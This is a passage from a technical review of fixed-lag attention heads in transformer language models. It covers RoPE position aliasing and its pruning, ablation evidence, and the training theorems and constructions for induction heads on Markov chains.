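All the heads that pass do so at lags below 5, partly because Cheng and colleagues searched only lags 0 to 4 and, with a much lower threshold, lags 500 to 5,000, where they found faint lines. They skipped the lags in between because nearby words are often related in meaning, so it is hard to attribute attention there to position alone. Some heads could therefore pass at lag 5 or 6. One candidate is L1H0 in Qwen (head 0 in layer 1, counting both from zero), which scores higher at lag 4 than at lag 3.

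### Heads that pass at several lags

Attention weights sum to one, so a head can pass with a score of at least 0.1 at up to ten lags. Many heads pass at more than one lag. Of the 56 heads that pass at lag 2, 43 also pass at lag 1. Four heads pass at every lag from 1 to 4: L0H1 in Gemma, L0H0 in Llama, and L1H17 and L6H15 in Qwen. Gemma's L0H1 gives 30% of its attention to lag 2, 20% to lag 3 and 10% to lag 4. It also gives at least 10% to lag 1, so these four lags receive at least 70% of its attention.

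Other heads pass at lag 2 or beyond without passing at lag 1. Llama's L1H21 passes only at lag 2, Gemma's L2H9 at lags 2 and 3, and Qwen's L1H0 at lags 3 and 4. All of the listed lag sets are contiguous except that of Qwen's L20H1, which is listed at lags 0 and 2 but not at lag 1. This gap may be an error, because the lag-1 list for Qwen contains no heads from layers 17 to 20. The difficulty that a single RoPE head has with sets such as {1,3} could explain why gaps are so rare, but skipping a lag may also rarely be useful in real text.

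A head that always splits its attention between two lags can have the same average attention at each lag as a head that switches between them. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* describes subword joiner heads, which attend only to earlier pieces of the current word. In a three-token word, such a head could attend to lags 1 and 2 at the third token, but only to lag 1 at the second. If the text has enough long words, the head might pass a test based on average attention at both lags, even though it follows word boundaries rather than distance.

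*WavePrune* (2026) avoids this ambiguity with a stricter definition, which requires a head to give at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention to one lag at a fraction of at least $1-\eta$ of positions. When both tolerances are small, a head can meet this condition at only one lag. With both at 10%, a head needs an average slash score of at least 0.81. Of the heads that Cheng and colleagues list for lags 1 to 4, only a previous-token head in Gemma's first layer scores that high.

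Several heads can also attend to the same lag. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) studies a model in which one head gives most of its attention to the previous token and many others give it a substantial share. The analysis splits the weight matrices into small components, some of which act across heads. Removing a single query component destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head where that attention had been moderate or large. The number of heads above a threshold is therefore not necessarily the number of separate mechanisms.

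### Why position determines the attention

If these heads depend on distance, they should favor the same lags even when the text is meaningless. Cheng and colleagues repeated the measurement on 500 sequences of 6,000 random tokens. Most heads kept at least half of their score, and many scored higher than on real text. Llama's L1H20 went from 0.33 to 0.75 at lag 1, and its L1H21 from 0.17 to 0.41 at lag 2. Real text probably draws some attention away from the favored lag.

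The result is weaker at lag 4. Of the five heads that pass at this lag on real text, only Qwen's L1H0 still reaches 0.1 on random tokens. Qwen's L6H15 drops from 0.11 to 0.05, so content probably accounts for much of its score on real text.

Cheng and colleagues traced the pattern to queries and keys that barely vary from token to token. They stacked the queries of a prompt into a matrix, before RoPE rotates them, and did the same with the keys. If all the rows pointed in one direction, the matrix would have rank one. They measured how close it came by

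$$r_1 = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the matrix's singular values, largest first. In each model, the average of $r_1$ over the slash-dominant heads exceeded 0.9 for the queries, the keys or both. For the keys of Gemma's L0H1 it was 0.99, compared with 0.34 for the vectors that the head receives as input.

If a head's keys are nearly constant but its queries vary, its attention doesn't depend on what the earlier tokens are, though the lag it attends to most can still vary with the current token.

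In the first layer, the causes are a component that all token vectors share in Gemma and Llama, and large constant vectors, called biases, in Qwen. The shared component puts the token vectors close to a cone around one direction, so they all make a similar angle with it. Across Gemma's vocabulary, the part of the token vector along this direction varies by only 4% to 8% in the heads that pass at short lags, compared with 20% to 34% in Llama. In one of Qwen's first-layer heads, the key bias has a length of 467, while the part of the key that depends on the token has an average length of only 7. Cheng and colleagues didn't trace the cause in later layers, where each vector also depends on the text before it.

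Some of these heads depend almost completely on RoPE's high frequencies. When Cheng and colleagues stopped the rotation for some of the high frequencies, the score of Gemma's best previous-token head at lag 1 fell from 0.90 to 0.04, but stopping it for medium or low frequencies left the score at 0.90. Llama's L0H0 also depends most on the high frequencies at lag 2. Its score fell from 0.18 to 0.07 without them, to 0.16 without the medium ones, and hardly at all without the low ones.

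Gemma's L0H1 doesn't follow this order. Its score at lag 2 fell from 0.30 to less than 0.09 whichever group they changed, while its score at lag 4 rose from 0.10 to 0.17. Some of its attention apparently moved to the longer lag.

### What the training theorem covers

Cheng and colleagues prove that gradient descent can produce a fixed-lag head on a regression task. The prompt alternates inputs and labels, $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \ldots$, and ends with an unlabeled input. Each label is the dot product of its input with a hidden vector that stays the same throughout the prompt. Because the inputs come from a small set of orthogonal vectors, the model can answer by finding an earlier copy of the final input and reading its label.

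The model is a two-layer disentangled transformer with one head per layer, and the proof relies on several simplifications:

- Every token vector contains the same shared part, kept in separate coordinates from the content. The first layer's queries and keys use only this shared part, so content can't affect where the head attends.
- Only the query matrices learn, first the one in layer one and then the one in layer two.
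- The frequencies $\theta_s$ that act on the shared part meet the pulse condition, which means that for some constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ and every distance $x$ up to the prompt length $N$,

$$\Big|\sum_s \cos(\theta_s x) - C_1\,\mathbf{1}[x=0] - C_2\Big| \le \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is at most of order $C_1/N$.

In the first stage of training, the first-layer head learns to attend almost entirely to the previous token, with an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$. In the second stage, the second head learns the matching step of an induction circuit. By the same argument, if the data placed each input $\ell$ positions before its label, a head would learn to attend $\ell$ positions back.

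The theorem therefore explains how a head can become sharp at one lag when the task requires that lag. But a condition that requires a single pulse doesn't explain why nearly all the real heads at lags 2 to 4 are much less sharp, or why many spread their attention over neighboring lags.

### Testing whether models use these lags

An attention map shows where a head reads from, but not whether the model uses that information. The value vectors might be close to zero, later layers might not use the head's output, or another head might supply the same information. Researchers test this by switching the head off, called ablation, and measuring what changes.

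Switching off heads that attend to the previous token (lag 1) had a clear effect in several experiments. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), switching off eight such heads in Pythia 1B cut the model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences from 4.05% to zero, while accuracy was 4.40% with comparable random heads switched off. The results for two OLMo models are less convincing, because one started at only 1% accuracy and the other also lost most of its accuracy when random heads were switched off. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) has a stronger example from Gemma-2 9B. The model learned from examples in the prompt to give sums that were one too high, and switching off its previous-token heads almost completely restored ordinary addition.

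The evidence for lags 2 to 4 in large models is less direct. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) gave models sequences built from chunks such as a b c, b c a and c b a. The token after c depends on which chunk c is in, so the model can't predict it from the current token alone. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they switched off L13H4, a previous-token head, and examined an induction head in the next layer. The induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to select those from the right kind of chunk.

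Saanum and colleagues conclude that chains of previous-token heads carry more distant context forward. A model can therefore use information from lag 2 without having any head that attends to that lag.

They also found a head, L14H8, that attends to several preceding tokens at once. When they switched off all the heads whose output revealed whether two successive chunks were the same, prediction accuracy fell sharply, much more than when they switched off the same number of other heads. They didn't switch off L14H8 alone. Heads that read several lags may contribute to the drop, but the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the previous-token heads.

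*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) provides indirect evidence from ordinary prose. When attention is pooled over all heads, a token that follows an earlier match of the last two tokens gets more than twice as much attention as one that follows a match of only the last token. A token that follows a three-token match gets even more. Some information about lags 2 and 3 must therefore reach the heads that do the matching, whether through a chain or through a head that attends to those lags.

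Models can also use several recent tokens without any fixed-lag head. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, classified all 16 heads of a two-layer attention-only model trained on text. They replaced each head's output with its average and checked which predictions worsened most. Two heads were previous-token heads, one attended to the current token and two were induction heads. They called the other 11 multigram heads, because they mainly help predict memorized token sequences, including ones with gaps such as "neither … nor" and "prevent … from". One head specializes in closing brackets and quotation marks, and usually attends to the opening one wherever it is.

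Most of the multigrams are three or four tokens long, and many consist of consecutive tokens. Multigram heads could therefore put much of their attention on lags 1 to 3 in ordinary text, and some might pass the 0.1 threshold. They should lose most of that attention on random tokens, which contain few memorized sequences. A head's score on random tokens is therefore better evidence of a fixed lag than its score on text.

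## Are the extra lags of a RoPE head useful?

A RoPE head that attends to one lag often attends to others, some of them hundreds of tokens further back, because each of its waves repeats. Researchers disagree about whether these extra lags help the model.

### One wave, many lags

A head for lag 1 that uses only RoPE's fastest pair of coordinates, or channel, attends almost as strongly to lag 45. This channel rotates by 1 radian per token, so its score at lag $\ell$, as a share of the maximum, is $\cos(\ell - 1)$. Other lags close to a whole number of turns from lag 1, such as 7 and 26, also score highly. If the channel has an amplitude of 5, softmax turns these scores into the following attention weights:

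| Lag | Score | Attention relative to lag 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 10% |
| 7 | 0.96 | 82% |
| 26 | 0.991 | 96% |
| 45 | 0.9998 | 99.9% |

Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) call this confusion between lags "position aliasing" in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably*. In an attention map, each repeat appears as an extra line parallel to the diagonal. *WavePrune* calls such a line a "ghost sub-diagonal".

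Even with slower channels, a head can't get rid of all these repeats. *WavePrune* proves this for a head with constant queries and keys. Let $L^*$ be the highest value that the logit $b_\ell$ reaches or approaches at any lag. Then for any tolerance $\tau > 0$, however small, infinitely many lags satisfy

$$b_\ell \ge L^* - \tau.$$

The proof uses the pigeonhole principle:

1. For each position, list how far every channel has rotated, ignoring whole turns. With 64 channels, this gives a point in a 64-dimensional box.
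2. Cut each side of the box into $m$ equal intervals, which divides the box into $m^{64}$ cells. There are infinitely many positions but finitely many cells, so some cell contains infinitely many positions.
3. Take the distance $P$ between the first position in that cell and any later one. Over this distance, every channel completes a whole number of turns to within $2\pi/m$. Adding $P$ to any lag therefore changes the logit by at most $2\pi/m$ times the sum of the amplitudes, which is as small as desired if $m$ is large enough.
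4. Start from a lag whose logit is within $\tau/2$ of $L^*$, and choose $m$ so that adding $P$ costs at most another $\tau/2$. Each of the infinitely many distances then gives another lag within $\tau$ of the top.

This doesn't contradict the previous-token proof by Barbero and colleagues, because that proof allows longer vectors for longer texts, while the theorem in *WavePrune* keeps the vectors fixed as the text gets longer.

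The theorem gives only a loose bound on how soon the repeats arrive. With ten intervals per channel, it guarantees a repeat only within about $10^{64}$ positions. A sharper version counts only the channels that matter, and head 20 in the first layer of Qwen3-8B actively uses just 7 of its 64. But even if those seven each had an amplitude of 1 and the rest had none, the formula would still allow the first repeat within 2 of the original logit to be 300 billion tokens away. Repeats are unavoidable in principle, but only measurements can show how much they matter in texts of ordinary length.

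### Structure or by-product?

Qwen's head 20 is a previous-token head with many visible repeats. Its attention map, averaged over 100 book excerpts of 4,096 tokens, has its strongest line at lag 1 and many fainter parallel lines at larger lags. Lag 1 gets at most 16% of the attention at about 95% of positions, so the head isn't sharp even there. Splitting the logits by channel shows that the contributions of the fast channels swing between positive and negative as the lag grows. Softmax turns the peaks of their sum into the lines on the map.

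Cheng and colleagues treat lines at long lags as fainter versions of the lines that slash-dominant heads have at short lags. They searched Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for lines at lags from 500 to 5,000, leaving out Gemma-7B because its context is too short. Three of the Qwen heads have lines at lags 804, 937 and 1,934. The scores are only around 0.001, but a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.0004 at lag 937 in a text of 6,000 tokens.

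Cheng and colleagues say that the long lines arise in the same way as the short ones and also pass information between tokens. The heads have nearly constant queries or keys, their lines persist on random tokens, and the scores fall most when the fast channels stop rotating. These results show that the lines come from RoPE rather than the content of the text. But accidental repeats would have the same properties, and Cheng and colleagues don't test whether the models use information from these lags.

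Repeats could be useful in some cases. A head for lags 1 and 7 could get both from a single fast channel, and a head that attends at regular intervals might help with a table whose rows all have the same length. *WavePrune* argues that repeats are harmful in tasks without such regular spacing, which it takes to include almost all language tasks. On this view, many of the extra lags are a by-product of the waves that a head needs for its intended lag, and they divert attention from that lag.

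### Removing the repeats

The best way to decide between these views is to remove the repeats and measure the effect. The method in *WavePrune* drops a channel's contribution to the logit at any distance longer than one full turn:

$$b_\ell = \sum_r A_r\cos(\theta_r\ell+\varphi_r)\,\mathbf{1}\!\left[\ell \le \frac{2\pi}{\theta_r}\right].$$

The channel with frequency 1 now contributes nothing after lag 6, so its peaks at lags 7 and 45 disappear. Channels that don't complete a turn within the text work as before. In Qwen's head 20, the extra lines disappear and the line at lag 1 remains.

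The table shows average scores before and after this change, with no further training, on HELMET, a set of long-text tasks. The averages cover six kinds of task at lengths of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Original | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.7 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.1 | 56.3 |
| Ministral3-3B | 39.1 | 39.7 |
| Gemma3-12B | 38.2 | 38.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 38.2 | 35.2 |

Only Qwen3-8B gained much. Its score rose by 10 points on learning new classification tasks from examples in the prompt and by 6 points on retrieving hidden information. Ministral and Gemma gained about half a point, which is weak evidence that the repeats hurt performance but suggests that these models can work without them.

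These tests didn't remove every repeat. The software gives each group of eight channels the cut-off of its slowest channel, because this runs efficiently. In Qwen3-8B, the fastest group therefore keeps all lags up to 28, which leaves the frequency-1 channel with peaks near lags 7, 14, 20 and 26. A version with exact cut-offs for each channel gave similar results at 32,000 tokens. Its score was highest when each channel kept slightly less than one turn, lower when channels kept more, and much lower when they kept far less.

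Training from scratch gives clearer evidence. The researchers replaced GPT-2's learned position embeddings with RoPE, trained the models on web text in sequences of 2,048 tokens, and tested them on sequences of up to 4,096. The table shows the prediction loss (lower is better) for the models with 345 million and 774 million parameters.

| Trained | Tested | 345M, 2,048 tokens | 345M, 4,096 tokens | 774M, 2,048 tokens | 774M, 4,096 tokens |
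|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 3.027 | 3.856 | 2.901 | 3.562 |
| Ordinary | Pruned | 3.026 | 3.331 | 2.900 | 3.180 |
| Pruned | Pruned | 3.020 | 3.095 | 2.897 | 2.954 |
| Pruned | Ordinary | 3.621 | 4.385 | 3.782 | 4.516 |

Pruning the repeats from an ordinary model barely changes its loss at the training length, so the model probably doesn't rely on them for much of its prediction. Restoring the repeats in a model trained without them makes it much worse. Ordinary training therefore seems to teach a model to tolerate the repeats at familiar lengths, but this tolerance partly fails at double the training length.

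These losses don't show which heads benefit. Repeats can also disturb heads that search for content, because fast channels raise or lower the score of the right token depending on its exact distance. *WavePrune* tests this by having small models recall a seven-digit number hidden in a long text. At double the training length, heads in the pruned model attended to the number much more consistently. Some of the improvement on ordinary text could therefore come from better retrieval rather than from better fixed-lag heads.

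### A task that needs four lags

A separate experiment tests short lags. In a Tetranacci sequence, each number is the sum of the previous four, and this version keeps only the last three digits:

$$a_n = (a_{n-1}+a_{n-2}+a_{n-3}+a_{n-4}) \bmod 1000.$$

Starting from 123, 456, 789 and 12, the next two values are 380 and 637. The model needs only lags 1 to 4, so any attention to earlier tokens is wasted.

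These lags are measured in values rather than tokens. A separator follows each value, and the model predicts the next value from the latest separator. If every value is a single token, the four values are at lags 1, 3, 5 and 7 from that separator. But a head doesn't have to skip the lags in between, because they all hold the same separator, which adds only a constant to the head's output. Since a sum is the same in any order, the task tests only whether heads can select the right lags, not whether the model distinguishes between them.

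The researchers trained the smallest GPT-2 model on sequences of 2,048 tokens and tested it at 4,096. They measured the attention on the nearest tokens, up to 15 places away, and averaged it over all 12 layers:

| Model | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.161 | 0.123 | 76.7% |
| Pruned | 0.179 | 0.148 | 82.8% |

The pruned model also had a much lower loss at the longer length. This fits the claim that distant repeats draw attention away from nearby tokens, and that longer texts contain more of these repeats. The difference in retained attention is modest, though, and the pruned model still loses 17%, perhaps partly because softmax gives some attention to every additional token. The measure also covers all tokens within 15 places, so it doesn't show whether attention became more accurate at the four lags that matter.

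### Why pruning hurts Llama

The Llama3.1-8B result is the strongest evidence that models can use a channel beyond its first turn. At 128,000 tokens, pruning cut the model's score for retrieving hidden information from 90.3 to 76.2. To find out why, the researchers hid a sentence near the middle of a 32,000-token text and checked which heads attended to it. Head 21 in layer 16 attended to it strongly, mainly through a channel that completes a turn every 571 tokens. The sentence was about 16,000 tokens away, so the channel had turned about 28 times, and pruning removes this signal.

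The head finds the sentence by its content, so this isn't evidence that models use extra lines at fixed lags. It does show that cutting off every channel after one turn can remove useful information. In *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, Chiang and Yogatama hypothesize that large rotations prevent models from using some coordinates over long distances, and they found low use of certain coordinates in a controlled experiment. The Llama head seems to be an exception.

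How it works is unclear. With a fixed query and key, moving the sentence by half a turn, about 285 tokens, would reverse the sign of the channel's contribution. The distance in this example could happen to make the contribution positive, or the query and key could adjust somehow to keep it positive. Testing the same sentence at many distances would help distinguish these explanations.

The researchers tried later cut-offs, pruning only the fastest channels, pruning only the first or last few layers, and further training with pruning in place, but none of these restored Llama's original performance. A later cut-off would have to keep about 28 turns to preserve this particular signal. Pruning only the first or last few layers would have preserved it, because layer 16 is in the middle of the model. Since performance still didn't recover, the problem must involve other heads too, and the researchers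 found similar patterns in some of them.

### Telling positions apart in long texts

Position aliasing affects more than fixed-lag heads. Du and colleagues prove that as a text grows, the probability that RoPE attention fails to favor a nearer position over a much farther one approaches 0.5. So does the probability that two keys swap rank when moved to a different position. Moving a key or replacing it with a different one can also leave the score unchanged. Their experiments suggest that many heads and layers are not enough to overcome these problems.

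Fast rotation explains why the odds approach 50-50. With Llama 3's settings, the fastest channel completes more than 5,000 turns in 32,768 tokens, while the slowest completes about a hundredth of a turn. Over such distances, the combined score of the fast channels behaves like random noise with a mean close to zero. When this noise decides a comparison between two distant positions, either can score higher. A head can still have a sharp peak at lag 1 in a text of limited length, because that peak doesn't depend on typical comparisons between distant positions.

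Designers can slow the channels down by raising the RoPE base, the number that sets how quickly the frequencies decrease from one channel to the next. Du and colleagues prove that this helps a model tell tokens apart but makes it worse at telling positions apart. A higher base leaves fixed-lag heads with fewer fast channels. Out of 64 channels, 17 rotate by at least 0.1 radians per token with the original base of 10,000, but only 11 do with Qwen3's base of one million.

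Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, agree that there is a tradeoff but see more room to improve existing models. (Two of them also worked on the paper with Harris.) They measure how well a head can distinguish neighboring lags by

$$g(\ell) = \frac{|b_{\ell+1}-b_\ell|}{\sqrt{\sum_r A_r^2}},$$

which is the change in the logit over one step, adjusted for the size of the amplitudes. Giving more of the total amplitude to the fast channels makes larger steps possible, but it also makes it more likely that a change of distance alone will reverse the head's preference between two keys. They prove that, under certain conditions, there is a length beyond which a given comparison between keys can't both keep such reversals rare and stay sensitive to single steps.

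Across 49 task settings, Wu and colleagues found that reversals were the main problem in reasoning tasks and insensitivity to position was the main problem in retrieval tasks. Adjusting the strength of the fast channels to suit the task raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 25 in Llama-3.1-8B, without further training. These are the largest gains across many settings, so typical gains may be much smaller. The Llama result still suggests that that model's fast channels can be badly balanced, even though cutting them off does harm.

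The tradeoff should matter less for a fixed-lag head, because its keys are nearly identical and it has few preferences between tokens to preserve. A head that searches for content must keep its preferences stable over long distances. *WavePrune* applies the same cut-offs to both kinds of head, but proposes learning separate cut-offs for each head in future work. Separate cut-offs could remove the repeats from a previous-token head while keeping the channel that Llama's layer-16 head uses for retrieval.

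## Can several heads hold one lag each, and does training find this?

Several heads can hold one lag each, and this is the simplest known way to keep lags separate. Each head in the first layer copies the token at its own lag into its own part of the vector, and a head in the second layer compares the copies. Small transformers learn this arrangement, but the main proof that training produces it for several lags assumes that the heads already favor different lags when training starts.

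### The construction

D'Angelo and colleagues give the weights in full for an order-$k$ Markov chain, using a disentangled transformer with relative position biases:

1. Head $h$ in the first layer ignores content. It has a large bias for lag $h$ and a bias of zero for every other lag, so its output at position $i$ is close to $x_{i-h}$. With $k$ heads, the vector at position $i$ becomes the list $(x_i, x_{i-1}, \ldots, x_{i-k})$.
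2. The single head in the second layer compares the last $k$ tokens of the sequence with the $k$ tokens before each position $j$. Each match adds to the logit:

$$s_{Tj} = \sum_{r=1}^{k} \beta_r\, \mathbf{1}\{x_{T-r+1} = x_{j-r}\}.$$

3. Softmax turns these logits into weights, and the head reads the token at each position $j$. The output is a weighted count of the tokens that followed similar contexts.

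The comparison is shifted by one place. The head compares the current token at the end of the sequence with the lag-1 copy at position $j$, and the lag-1 copy at the end with the lag-2 copy at position $j$. This shift puts identity blocks just above the diagonal of the second layer's weight matrix and zeros everywhere else.

The sequence A B C B A D A B shows how this works for $k=2$. The last token is B and the one before it is A, so the head looks for positions with B at lag 1 and A at lag 2. It skips the first two positions, which have fewer than two tokens before them.

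| Position | Token | Lag-1 copy | Lag-2 copy | Matching lags | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | B | A | 1 and 2 | $\beta_1+\beta_2$ |
| 4 | B | C | B | none | 0 |
| 5 | A | B | C | 1 | $\beta_1$ |
| 6 | D | A | B | none | 0 |
| 7 | A | D | A | 2 | $\beta_2$ |
| 8 | B | A | D | none | 0 |

Position 6, which a single averaging head would confuse with position 3, gets a logit of zero. As the $\beta$ values grow, all the attention moves to position 3 and the model predicts C, as the conditional 2-gram does.

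Rajaraman and colleagues define an order-$k$ induction head by this behavior: its attention to a position is at its maximum if and only if all $k$ preceding tokens match. Their Theorem 4.4 says that an attention-only transformer with two layers and $k$ heads can represent the conditional $k$-gram with vectors of length

$$d = (k+2)S + k + 1,$$

where $S$ is the number of possible tokens. The vector has one block of $S$ numbers for the current token, $k$ blocks for the copies and one for the output. The other $k+1$ numbers are for finding positions. The example above needs a length of only 19. With ten tokens and eight lags, the length is 109, although there are 100 million possible contexts.

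The theorem lets the logits grow without limit, but moderate precision is enough in practice. With a number of bits proportional to $\log T$, the construction's error is at most of order $1/T$ for sequences of length $T$. Its main drawback is that it needs more heads as the number of lags grows. Other constructions by Rajaraman and colleagues use one head per layer.

Copying heads are also useful when the transition probabilities are fixed, as in an n-gram language model, which predicts each token from the $n-1$ tokens before it. Svete and Cotterell (2024), in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, proved that a transformer can represent any such model exactly, giving each string the same probability as the n-gram model does. In their illustration, three heads read the three previous tokens for a 4-gram model. The transformer only has to look up the probabilities for that context,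 so it doesn't need a second attention layer to search for earlier matches.

Svete and Cotterell's proofs use hard attention, which reads only the highest-scoring tokens, or sparse attention, which can give some tokens a weight of exactly zero. Svete and Cotterell leave ordinary softmax attention, which copies tokens only approximately, for separate work. They also put $n-1$ start symbols before the text so that even the first real token has a full context.

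### Lag sets with gaps

Each head can attend to any one lag, so copying from lags 1, 3 and 4 needs three heads, as does copying from lags 1, 2 and 3. No head needs two attention peaks, so this avoids the trouble a single RoPE head has with a set such as {1,3}.

*Unveiling Induction Heads* allows gaps in the lag set and adds a blank position at the end of the sequence, where the next token will go. There, as at every earlier position, the head for lag 3 copies the token three places back. The query and the keys therefore contain copies from the same lags, so they can be matched without a shift even when the lag set has gaps.

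Without the blank position, the model makes its prediction one place earlier. For the lag set {1,3,4}, the keys still need copies from lags 1, 3 and 4, but the query needs the tokens at lags 0, 2 and 3. None of the three heads copies from lag 2, so the simplest fix is to add a fourth head that does. A contiguous set such as {1,2,3} doesn't have this problem, because the query needs lags 0, 1 and 2, which the vector already contains.

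### Learning a single lag

Nichani and colleagues used a task in which each token depends on at most one earlier token, its parent. The dependency graph is the same for every sequence, but the transition probabilities change between sequences. They proved that gradient descent makes the first layer attend to each token's parent.

Their proof assumes that the first layer's position weights start at zero, so attention is initially uniform and no lag has an advantage. The second layer starts with a weak preference for matching tokens. Gradient descent trains the first layer, then the second. The proof also requires the last token of the prompt to be drawn uniformly at random, a condition that *Unveiling Induction Heads* later removed.

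The argument depends on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one random variable reduces uncertainty about another. For each pair of positions, the gradient of the first layer's attention reflects the mutual information between their tokens. A token depends on earlier tokens only through its parent, so no other earlier token is more informative about it than the parent. In an order-1 chain, for example, the token two places back affects the current token only through the token between them. The parent's weight therefore grows fastest, and softmax eventually gives the parent nearly all the attention. If every token depended on the one three places back, the same process would produce a head for lag 3.

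In experiments by Nichani and colleagues, trained transformers recovered a wide variety of graphs. The researchers use one head per parent when a token has several parents, but their proof about training covers only tokens with one parent.

Edelman and colleagues showed that the circuit doesn't form gradually. Their two-layer models, trained on order-1 chains, went through distinct phases:

- At first, they gave every token the same probability.
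- They then predicted from how often each token had appeared in the sequence so far.
- Finally, they switched quickly to counting what had followed the current token, which is the correct solution.

Edelman and colleagues found evidence that the middle solution may delay the final one. In the construction, if every $\beta$ is zero, the second layer attends equally to all positions and produces token frequencies, whatever the first layer has copied. This may be why the middle solution is easy to reach. Copying at the right lag and matching the copies are useful only together.

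Edelman and colleagues reported that, for longer contexts, models with one head did no better than using only the previous token. But Rajaraman and colleagues trained a two-layer, one-head model for longer, and it learned Markov chains up to order 4. Training can therefore find solutions other than one head per lag.

Trained heads may also depart from fixed lags when the context is longer. Rajaraman and colleagues trained a model on order-1 chains, and its first-layer attention fell almost entirely on the previous token and hardly changed with the sequence's content. In models trained on higher-order chains, content influenced attention more.

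### Dividing several lags among heads

Unlike learning one lag, learning several requires different heads to specialize in different lags. If all the heads start with identical weights and the later layers treat them alike, gradient descent gives them identical updates and they never separate. Random starting weights can break this symmetry in ordinary training, whereas the proof in *Unveiling Induction Heads* assumes it is broken.

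Its model has one first-layer head for each lag in a window of $M$ lags, but the task may depend on only some of them. A feed-forward layer between the two attention layers selects which copies to use. It has a trainable coefficient $c_S$ for each set $S$ of heads, up to a maximum size. Once each head copies its own lag, the similarity between position $l$ and the blank position is approximately

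$$s_l \approx \sum_S p_S\, \mathbf{1}\{\text{the tokens match at every lag in } S\}, \qquad p_S = \frac{c_S^2}{\sum_{S'} c_{S'}^2}.$$

The second attention layer multiplies this similarity by a trainable number $a$ and applies softmax. If $p_S$ is close to one for $S=\{1,2\}$, a position has similarity 1 if both lags match and 0 if only one or neither does. In the construction by D'Angelo and colleagues, by contrast, each matching lag adds to the logit.

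This strict test requires a large feed-forward layer, with a coordinate for every combination of tokens at the lags in each set. Three tokens and sets of at most two out of three heads require 37 coordinates. Ten tokens and sets of up to three heads require 1,331.

Training favors the set with the highest value of

$$\tilde I(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\sum_{e}\frac{\mu(e \mid Z_S)^2}{\mu(e)} - 1\Big)\,\mu(Z_S)\right].$$

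Here $Z_S$ stands for the tokens at the lags in $S$, $\mu(e)$ is the overall probability of token $e$, and $\mu(e \mid Z_S)$ is its probability given those tokens. The expression in large parentheses measures how informative the context $Z_S$ is. The factor $\mu(Z_S)$ is the probability of that context. It penalizes large sets because contexts with more tokens recur less often.

If all contexts are equally likely and there are $d$ possible tokens, each added lag carries a penalty that divides the score by $d$. With three tokens, a second lag raises the score only if it more than triples the information. Training can therefore leave out a lag that the task uses. The penalty doesn't shrink in longer sequences, even though they contain enough examples to estimate more detailed contexts. The researchers identify two cases in which training selects exactly the right lags: when there is only one,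 and when the feed-forward layer can choose only among sets of the correct size.

The proof has four main assumptions:

- **Heads:** There is at least one head per lag in the window, and head $h$ already favors lag $h$ by a wide margin.
- **Second layer:** The number $a$ starts positive but very small, at most of order $L^{-3/2}$ for a sequence of length $L$. Second-layer attention is therefore almost uniform at first.
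- **Training order:** Gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, trains the feed-forward layer first, then the position biases and finally $a$.
- **Data:** The sequence is long, and every token has at least some minimum probability in every context.

The condition on the heads is demanding. With $H$ heads, it implies that each head starts with at least this share of its attention on its own lag:

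$$\Big(1 + \frac{\Delta\tilde I}{14\,\tilde I(S^*)}\Big)^{-1/(2H)},$$

where $S^*$ is the best set and $\Delta\tilde I$ is its lead over the next best. The lead can't exceed $\tilde I(S^*)$, so with three heads the share is at least 98.9%. The theorem mostly explains how a model selects among copying heads and sharpens them. It explains much less about how heads with no preference come to divide the lags among themselves.

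Under these assumptions, the best set comes to dominate exponentially fast. The selected heads then sharpen at a polynomial rate, and $a$ eventually grows only logarithmically. The final model approximates a count of exact matches at the selected lags, with an error of order at most $L^{-1/8}$. Halving that bound requires a sequence 256 times as long, so the bound is of little use for short sequences.

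The experiments needed a less favorable initialization than the proof does. They used a vocabulary of three tokens, sequences of 100 tokens, three heads and the lag set {1,2}. Most transition probabilities were close to zero or one, which makes the context very informative. When training was split into stages, each head started with about 91% of its attention on its own lag. The feed-forward layer quickly selected {1,2}, the heads for those lags became sharper, and the unused head for lag 3 hardly changed.

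The researchers then trained all the weights together, with each head starting with about 57% of its attention on its own lag. The feed-forward layer first selected the wrong set, {2,3}. It later switched to {1,2}, and the loss fell sharply. The correct set ended with a share of about 0.6, and two other sets had about 0.2 each. Training without stages found the right lags but selected them less cleanly. The theory allows sets with gaps between the lags, but every experiment used the contiguous set {1,2}.

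### Giving weight to partial matches

D'Angelo and colleagues show that the second-layer head can do more than count exact matches. For each earlier position $s$, they define a match mask, the set of lags at which its context agrees with the current one:

$$M_s = \{r \in \{1,\ldots,k\} : x_{T-r+1} = x_{s-r}\}.$$

Let $N_M$ be the number of positions whose mask is exactly $M$, and $N_M(m)$ the number of those positions that hold token $m$. The prediction is then

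$$P(m) = \frac{\sum_{M} e^{|\beta|_M}\, N_M(m)}{\sum_{M} e^{|\beta|_M}\, N_M}, \qquad |\beta|_M = \sum_{r \in M}\beta_r.$$

If all the $\beta$ values are equal, each additional matching lag multiplies a position's weight by $e^\beta$. In the sequence A B C B A D A B, this gives the following predictions:

| $\beta$ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 17% | 17% |
| 1 | 34% | 13% | 47% | 6% |
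| 2 | 20% | 3% | 75% | 1% |
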